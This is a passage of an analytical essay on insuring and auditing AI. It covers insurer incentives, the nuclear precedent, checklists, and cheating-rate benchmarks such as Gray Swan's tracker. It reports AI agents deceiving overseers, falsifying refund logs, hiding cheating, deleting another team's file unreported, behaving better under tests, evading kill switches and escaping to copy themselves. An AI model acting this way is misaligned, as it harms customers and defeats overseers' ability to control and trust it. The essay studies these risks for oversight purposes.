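Talesh documented how insurers behave but did not measure whether insured companies suffered fewer attacks than similar uninsured ones. A direct test would follow comparable companies before and after some of their insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely both to accept the requirement and to avoid attacks for other reasons. Insurers have the claims records for such a study, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that these records do not always reliably show which safeguards a company had when it was attacked.

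Trout instead uses the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, the ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%. It jumped in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the jump mainly to side effects of the pandemic and concludes that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall.

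The 2017 loss ratio of 32.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Trout puts the insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion. According to Talesh, American cyber premiums reached only $3.1 billion in 2019, after growing by half in three years. The 2017 ratio therefore represents at most about $1 billion in claims, so most of these losses must have fallen on other kinds of insurance, other countries or later years. The ratio may have been low partly because cyber policies did not pay for NotPetya damage.

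An insurer can also have a good loss ratio while its customers are hacked often. If it collects $100 million in premiums and pays $90 million in claims, its loss ratio is 90%. If it then doubles its prices, keeps its customers and pays the same claims the next year, the ratio falls to 45%, even if the insurer has prevented no attacks. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits contribute to insurers' profits, and that the figures are little evidence of whether insurers can distinguish one customer's risk from another's.

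Research on other kinds of insurance gives mixed results. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers who bought car insurance. Trout also reports that pollution insurance sometimes increased small, frequent releases but seems to have reduced severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. The pollution results fit his view that insurers work hardest to prevent large losses.

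### Why AI could be harder to insure than hacking

Schwarcz and Wolff first discuss the lack of data on cyber incidents. Companies long kept most incidents secret because the law required them to report only breaches of personal data. Insurers therefore covered mainly those breaches at first, since they were the only kind of incident for which insurers had some figures. When insurers began covering ransomware, attackers changed their methods. The surge in claims took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

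Some AI risks would be easier to count. A crash involving a self-driving car is hard to hide, and insurers may soon have records of enough crashes to predict the next year's. They will find it much harder to count the times an agent transfers money wrongly or a chatbot fails a suicidal user. Sometimes nobody will know that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses a model to write malware. The retailer's false refund approvals could be missing from an insurer's records simply because the agent deceived the only people who might have reported them.

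Insurers would also struggle to assess each company. Their cyber questionnaires often don't show whether a company has set up its encryption correctly, and most insurers have no staff who can answer the additional questions an AI system raises.

Even an insurer with plenty of experts would have to decide which safeguards to demand. Insurers commonly require firewalls and encryption without good evidence about which measures prevent the most losses. There is even less agreement about AI safeguards. An insurer could require every AI agent to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, but would not know how many claims a given test prevents.

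A single faulty model could also lead to many claims at once, which adds to these problems. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers facing these problems to reduce their customers' legal exposure and require symbolic safeguards, but accept that insurers may still play an important role in covering some AI risks.

### Trout's reply

Trout accepts that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past losses. But he argues that every new risk lacks a history, and that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor. An insurer can attack a live AI system thousands of times at little cost, but can't melt down a reactor as a test. He wants insurers to test systems repeatedly and require a demanding safety standard before selling a policy.

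His more important argument concerns how developers behave without insurance. If a company already took exactly the right amount of care, an insurer could only make matters worse. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little, for several reasons:

- They are racing for a market in which the leader may win most of the profit, so a delay for safety is expensive.
- A company pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors can copy much of the result.
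- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each gains from the others' caution and has less reason to pay for its own.
- Young companies run by optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.
- A developer may expect the government to rescue an important industry or compensate victims.
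- A company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that point do not deter it. Trout finds little evidence that this problem, known as *judgment-proofness*, affects the major developers much at present, but a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any of them.

Insurance could correct some of this, because an annual premium is harder for an optimistic founder to ignore than a disaster that may never happen. An insurer that covers several developers also has no stake in which of them wins the race, and it benefits when a safety technique discovered at one spreads to the rest.

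Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders. Users who get bad answers from a chatbot can complain or switch to a competitor, but people harmed by a model they never used can't put that pressure on its developer. Trout's example is a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something partly similar when they attacked Hugging Face.

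An insurer cannot learn about such risks by selling cheap policies and waiting for claims, because the first claim might bankrupt it. If it had billions of dollars at stake, it would have to study how an accident could happen and insist on safeguards beforehand. But insurers can also decline to take the risk, and Trout expects most of them to do so if they have the choice.

### The nuclear precedent

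The government had to persuade American insurers to cover nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, clarified who was liable, and provided government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurance companies formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier.

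Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. A *reactor-year* is one reactor running for one year, so at that rate a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years. The latest government estimate at the time was one in 20,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 200 years for the same fleet. According to Trout, a 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate.

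Premiums are an imperfect guide to what insurers believe. If an insurer charges $250,000 a year and promises to pay $100 million after a meltdown, the premium implies a one-in-400 chance of a meltdown each year. If half the premium covers expenses, profit and an allowance for uncertainty, the insurer's own estimate is one in 800. Trout says that insurers charge extra for uncertain risks. But an ordinary margin would not explain a fifty-fold difference from the government's figure, so insurers probably were more pessimistic than the government and closer to the truth.

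Estimating a danger correctly does not prevent it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operator had liability insurance from the nuclear pool. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but adds that it is hard to tell how many accidents would have happened without the insurers.

After the accident, operators realised that a disaster at any plant threatened all of them, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its policyholders). An operator must belong to the institute to buy this insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Serious safety incidents have since fallen to less than a tenth of their earlier level, and Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit. But the federal regulator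 had the power to close plants throughout this period, and Trout also describes the threat of tougher regulation as important to keeping the industry's self-policing effective.

The insurers' share of the risk has also stayed limited. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957. An insurer whose payout stops at $500 million has the same reason to prevent a $1 billion accident as a $100 billion one. Trout thinks a high limit does little damage, because once potential losses pass a certain level, larger ones would not make companies and insurers much more careful.

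An insurer's engineer can return to a reactor after a year and find largely the same machine, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its model several times. Trout expects AI insurers to face less deliberate evasion than cyber insurers do, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators", but that exception covers many alignment concerns. His best reason for thinking AI easier to insure than nuclear power is that AI is cheap to test. However, tests are least reliable when a model can recognise them and behave better during them, which a reactor cannot do.

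### Fires, factories and cars

Trout also gives older examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers funded crash ratings after the Second World War and lobbied for airbags, contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century.

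Insurers plausibly helped in all three cases, but the falling rates don't show how much. Roads, medicine and traffic law also improved over the century, and part of the fall in deaths came before the crash ratings. Between 1926 and 1945, the Depression and a world war changed the kind of work people did and who did it. The study of monitored drivers is better evidence because it examines one specific thing an insurer did.

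These examples also had features that AI lacks. A factory inspector could see an unguarded blade, and an insurer could count severed fingers. Once the law made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, an insurer gained little by arguing about blame, so preventing injuries became the better way to save money. For this reason, Trout wants similar no-fault liability for AI catastrophes.

### A mutual or a narrow mandate

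Trout would prefer that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. Each would pay according to its risk and the scale of its activity. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, fund safety research they could all use, and pressure a careless member. No single developer would control the mutual's board. According to Trout, an existing law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

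If developers did not cooperate, Trout would have the government require insurance. He compares two designs:

| | Broad mandate, which he rejects | Narrow mandate, which he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Many, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
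| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Captives that insure only their parent | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely result | Cheap policies, little inspection | A specialised insurer with a strong reason to inspect |

Trout bars captive insurers because they are not independent enough to check the developer. He also expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government could then threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool like the nuclear one, which would probably charge more than a mutual. AIUC backs insurance for AI agents, so the broad mandate might well bring it more customers than the design Trout recommends. But a mutual would still need standards and tests, both of which AIUC sells.

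Trout's contacts suggest that insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, but a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold would have to spend 24% to 40% of its revenue. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover.

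A mutual would not spread the risk very well either. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million. But if all five relied on the same flawed safety technique and each caused a $2 billion loss, each would pay $2 billion, as if it had no partners. Trout agrees that pooling works poorly for catastrophes, and values the insurer mainly for the inspections and research it would have reason to carry out.

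It is less certain that a mutual would be strict. Its members would know the technology best, but they would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient rules. Trout points out that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping standards low. No-fault liability would remove that incentive. He also wants any insurer that satisfies the mandate to have a high financial rating, which would make it harder for developers to push premiums below what the real risk justifies.

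Nuclear operators' experience suggests that shared liability may not be enough to make an industry police itself. A 1975 law required them to contribute to one another's losses after a major accident, but they did not build an effective body to police themselves until Three Mile Island had happened and they were paying premiums in advance. Frontier AI developers might likewise wait for a disaster unless a government made them pay beforehand.

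### Where the two sides agree

Both sides expect the insurance market to do little about catastrophic AI risk without government intervention. They agree that insurers will have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones, that lawyers can hide the lessons of an incident, and that companies should have to report more. Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, welcomes the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. Trout adds that even sceptics accept that specialised insurers and mutuals can reduce losses.

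Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about what governments should do while insurers still know so little. Trout would make a few developers buy a large amount of cover soon, because an insurer with billions of dollars at risk would have to find out more. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should gather the information themselves. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would collect the data.

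## Which concerns about misaligned AI reach checklists, certificates and policies?

Whether insurers or governments collect the data on AI failures, they will learn little about dangers that their forms leave out. Alignment researchers worry about dangers such as models that deceive their overseers, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and loss of human control.

All three could happen to the furniture retailer. Its agent would deceive an overseer if it logged a refund as approved by a supervisor who never saw it. It would behave differently in a test if it refused an invented customer's tempting request and then paid a real customer who asked for the same thing. The retailer would lose control if a supervisor switched the agent off and it kept paying refunds through another account.

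*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control much as the EU's Code of Practice does. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member panel. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that the attack on Hugging Face involved a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty about one reassuring.

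### Three concerns in seven documents

The table starts with documents written for frontier developers and ends with one that could be in the retailer's insurance policy. The developer's framework is from Google DeepMind, which added a threshold for deceptive reasoning to it in February 2025. The law-firm checklist is Skadden's alert on SB 53. Application forms differ between insurers, so the insurance document is CG 40 47, the broadest of the standard generative AI exclusions.

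| Document | Which of the three it names | Does anyone test behaviour? | Threshold | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Deception and loss of control; test detection only indirectly | Yes, Google does | Enough stealth and awareness that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control | Google monitors the model's written reasoning |
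| SB 53 | Deception and loss of control | As the developer's own framework provides | The developer sets it for capabilities; the law sets it for catastrophic harm | The developer reports serious incidents; large developers risk fines for silence or for breaking their frameworks |
| EU Code of Practice | All three | Yes, the developer and usually outside evaluators | The developer defines tiers of risk | The developer must make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
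| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, unless the company lists them as risks | If the company's procedure requires it | The company sets it | The company corrects its process or may lose the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Deception, mainly of users | Yes, at least every three months | No maximum rate of deception in the requirement | The seller fixes the agent or goes without a certificate |
| Skadden's alert | Deception, but not in the recommended steps | No | None | Nothing |
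| CG 40 47 | None | No | None | The insurer refuses the claim |

Deception means something different at each stage. Google's threshold concerns whether a model can undermine its overseers unnoticed. SB 53 requires a report when a model has actually deceived its developer, but only in serious cases. According to CompliancePoint, AIUC-1 lists deception as a harmful output alongside angry responses, offensive content and bias. That wording mainly concerns lies to customers, not falsified logs. An insurer using CG 40 47 can refuse the claim whether or not anyone lied.

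Test detection gets the least attention. Only the EU code names it directly, and SB 53 requires developers to report a deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke one. That exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to look, but it doesn't address models that pass because they noticed the test. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and they found signs of such recognition in some of their own test runs. They took their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but admitted that this precaution was far from enough. An underwriter who receives only a pass rate from the vendor won't see this caveat, but she could ask how the agent's test results compare with records of its live use.

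Loss of control is easier to put on a checklist because engineers can build equipment against it. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) describes a legal framework that connects broad principles such as safety to named controls, including a kill switch, a *sandbox* that isolates the agent from other systems, and limits on how fast and how widely the agent can act. A lawyer can ask for each of these by name. But a yes to "Does the agent have a kill switch?" shows only that the switch exists, not that it works. The vendor could test it by pressing it during a busy hour and counting the refunds that go out in the next ten minutes, including any that the agent had already scheduled.

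Some compliance experts still consider the more extreme versions of this danger remote. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues treated AI systems evading human oversight as a practical problem for companies under the EU's AI Act, but they said in a footnote that a system changing its own goals without outside control belonged to "the domain of science fiction". Five months later, the UN panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

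### What compliance staff find difficult

*Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven people who worked with AI in Germany about how the act affected their jobs. The interviews took place in July and August 2024, just as the act entered into force. The participants saw its main purpose as protecting private individuals and their data, and were unsure how to fit its requirements into their development work. Among technical matters, they stressed transparency, explainability and monitoring. One participant, a project manager at an industry association, complained that nobody had standardised terms such as "safe" or "human-centric" AI.

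Monitoring could catch the retailer's agent, depending on what it monitors. The agent's own explanations would be less reliable. But seven interviews from 2024 are weak evidence about what compliance staff do now that far more companies use agents.

Lawo and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Liebl and Klein found that most practitioners considered record-keeping, technical documentation and human oversight manageable, although fewer than a quarter of respondents rated most of the act's requirements as straightforward. Participants in a study by Koh and colleagues found the documentation burdensome and needed better access to legal advice. It is surprising that practitioners considered human oversight manageable. Perhaps they had in mind naming a responsible person to monitor a display, which is much easier than supervising a system that hides what it does.

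These findings suggest that documents and legal interpretation already take considerable effort, and few compliance officers could investigate a model's concealed behaviour without an engineer's help. The findings don't show how staff divide their hours. Lawo and colleagues connect the "checklist mentality" in AI regulation to an argument by the AI ethicist Brent Mittelstadt. He argues that a doctor is accountable for her patients' health even when her hospital has other goals, while an AI developer has no comparable duty that takes priority over the employer's aims.

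### Could a cheating rate enter contracts and premiums?

Such staff would find a published score easier to use than a test they had to design. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes the share of test runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, which Gray Swan files under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

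Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) relays an interview in which Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that a company running an openly available model itself wants to know that the model is reasonably well aligned by default.

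The retailer's lawyer could require the vendor to name the model behind its agent, and to get the retailer's consent before switching to one that cheats in more than 5% of Gray Swan's runs. An underwriter could put the same condition in an insurance policy without a site visit. This condition would be much better than asking the vendor for a written policy on AI testing, because the vendor cannot lower a model's cheating rate by writing a document.

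Such a term could spread quickly if large buyers wanted it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were offering similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so they could do the same. But copyright was an easier case because legal departments already understood copyright claims and knew roughly what they might cost.

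The 5% limit would also be hard to apply fairly. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal puts the range of uncertainty at 1.2% to 7.8%, so whether the model met the limit would depend partly on luck. A buyer could still use the scores to avoid a model that cheats half the time.

Insurers would have more trouble turning the rate into a price. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and runs on a model that scored 4.1%. Most refunds are below the limit and give the agent no reason to cheat. If only 200 give it a reason, the rate implies about eight false approvals a month, compared with 410 if it is applied to every refund. Even the lower estimate assumes that the agent behaves at the retailer as the model did in the test, although the vendor has added its own instructions, tools and perhaps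 other agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy: 70% did so, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

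If the vendor's agents can read one another's past cases, the rest might therefore learn from a single successful false approval. The retailer would not discover that risk from a low score for a model working alone. Vaid's figures may be higher than a normal business would see, because in at least some of the experiments agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. But an agent that earns a good score for every complaint it closes has a similar incentive.

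Gray Swan also has to detect cheating before it can count it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable at this, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a computer can recognise when an agent uses one. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It found cheating in 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The models often failed to admit cheating when questioned. The institute also found, according to CyberScoop, that they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers at NIST caution that their counts show what their tool detected and are not "an absolute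 claim about the behavior of any model".

The institutes test different tasks and use different definitions, so a contract would have to specify which institute's test counts, and which version. Otherwise a vendor could pick whichever published rate made its model look best.

Once sales depended on the score, developers would work to improve it. Some would train models to cheat less, which is what buyers want. But a developer could also produce a model that recognises this type of test and behaves well only when it sees one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but not from learning to recognise the tests.

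Ranking models by cheating rate could also concentrate an insurer's risk. If thousands of customers switched to the best-scoring model, each might have fewer losses in an ordinary year, but a single fault in that model could affect them all at once. The insurer would want to reward low cheating rates without pushing every customer towards the same developer.

A cheating rate also leaves out most of what goes wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents have described in public. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose, 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. One incident could have several labels. Nobody verified the reports, and they come from places such as GitHub, where programmers are likely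 to be overrepresented. The true share of cheating may be higher, because users cannot report a cheat they never noticed. Cheating may also be a sign of more serious misbehaviour to come. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to do worse things.

A buyer would also want to know who pays Gray Swan. The company says it funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its staff wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and with British and American government testers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

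These ties do not show that Gray Swan favoured anyone. Google's newest models were among the strongest in its test of hidden malicious instructions, but models from Nvidia, which is developing 12 further benchmarks with Gray Swan, did badly in both tests. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they cannot rerun the private test items and have to trust the company about those. Insurers could pay a second laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests under a confidentiality agreement before tying premiums to the score.

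### People and money from alignment organisations

The new auditing and insurance organisations have similar ties to the field. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, was a product lead at Anthropic and sits on the board of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer and sits on its board, according to the article they wrote with Trout. Dattani had also been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he worked on insurance.

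According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI, the institute that proposed the four assurance levels, had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million at its launch. Its founder, Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. Donors included AIUC, employees of leading AI companies, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Brundage said that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

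These people bring knowledge that insurers and auditors would otherwise take years to acquire. For example, AIUC advises banks to treat an agent's written reasoning as unverified, while an ordinary underwriter might well have accepted it as a record of what happened. Similar ideas have reached established auditing firms. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman warns that human oversight of an agent can be "compressed or absent" and that the agent's behaviour can change with its context.

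But the ideas change when they become a product. Although one of METR's directors co-founded AIUC, the part of AIUC-1 on catastrophes covers the misuse of agents for cyberattacks or weapons, not agents that escape control. The most likely explanation is that vendors buy the certificate to win customers such as the retailer, who are more likely to ask about wrong refunds than about a model copying itself to another server.

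The same ties create a conflict of interest, since AIUC gains when buyers think that AI agents are dangerous enough to need certificates but safe enough to insure. AIUC gives money to AVERI, whose proposals would increase demand for audits, and it accredits the auditors who check companies against its own standard. METR's research could also raise or lower AIUC's sales. If METR found that a common safeguard did not work, and AIUC had certified agents that relied on it, Dattani would have responsibilities to both organizations.

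There is no evidence that any of this has changed a published finding. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended functionally independent reviewers, with outside assessment where a bank lacks the skills, but said that the rules need not prescribe a particular certification framework. That counts somewhat in the company's favour, although a general requirement for outside assurance would still enlarge its market.

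Barring everyone with such ties would leave very few people who could test a model for deception. The organisations could instead address specific conflicts. AVERI could publish how much each AI company's employees have given, and whether those donors own shares in the company. Dattani could leave the room when METR's board discusses work that affects products AIUC has certified.

### Should deployers have to check for misalignment?

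There is a good argument for leaving deception off the retailer's checklist. The retailer cannot retrain the model or inspect its weights, and has no researchers who could interpret them. If an insurer asked 10,000 shops whether their models were secretly pursuing other aims, the shops could only guess. The few companies that build the models are in a much better position to answer.

European law already divides the work in roughly this way. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats a general-purpose model and an agent built on it as separate objects, and that the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer can have different duties. They advise the agent's provider to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does, which data it uses, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. For a customer-service agent, the inventory would include reading orders,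 paying refunds and opening support tickets. The provider can write it without any theory of the model's aims. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly advises deployers to limit agents' autonomy, contain their failures and prepare to recover from mistakes.

A narrow checklist can protect against deception without naming it. If the retailer's lawyer demanded a separate approval system, a dishonest agent could not get past the refund limit by falsifying a log. That one control is more useful to the retailer than a ten-page policy on AI alignment. A short form can therefore still address concerns about misalignment, if it asks about controls that work whatever the agent intends.

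The argument is weaker where deployers and vendors help to cause the problem. If it was the vendor or the retailer that chose to reward the agent for closing complaints, that company could switch to a target that counts only refunds that customers were owed. The vendor also decides whether its agents can see one another's work, which greatly affected how many agents cheated in Vaid's experiments. Both decisions can be made without access to the model's weights.

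Containment may also become harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that current safeguards may fail against agents that can work out how the safeguards operate and evade them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, wants assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it. If each party tested only its own part, the developer would test the model, the retailer would test its payment limit, and possibly nobody would test whether this model can get past that limit. The vendor is best placed to test this, because it can run the complete agent against a copy of the retailer's payment system.

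Deployers also have evidence that developers need. A developer's tests may never reproduce the conditions in which an agent falsifies a refund, but the retailer's bank records will contain the result. SB 53 and RAISE do not oblige the retailer to report it. An insurer could make reporting such incidents a condition of cover, and promise not to raise the premium of a customer who reports one promptly. If 300 retailers then reported the same kind of falsified refund after the same model update, the insurer could warn the developer while each retailer still thought it had an isolated fault.
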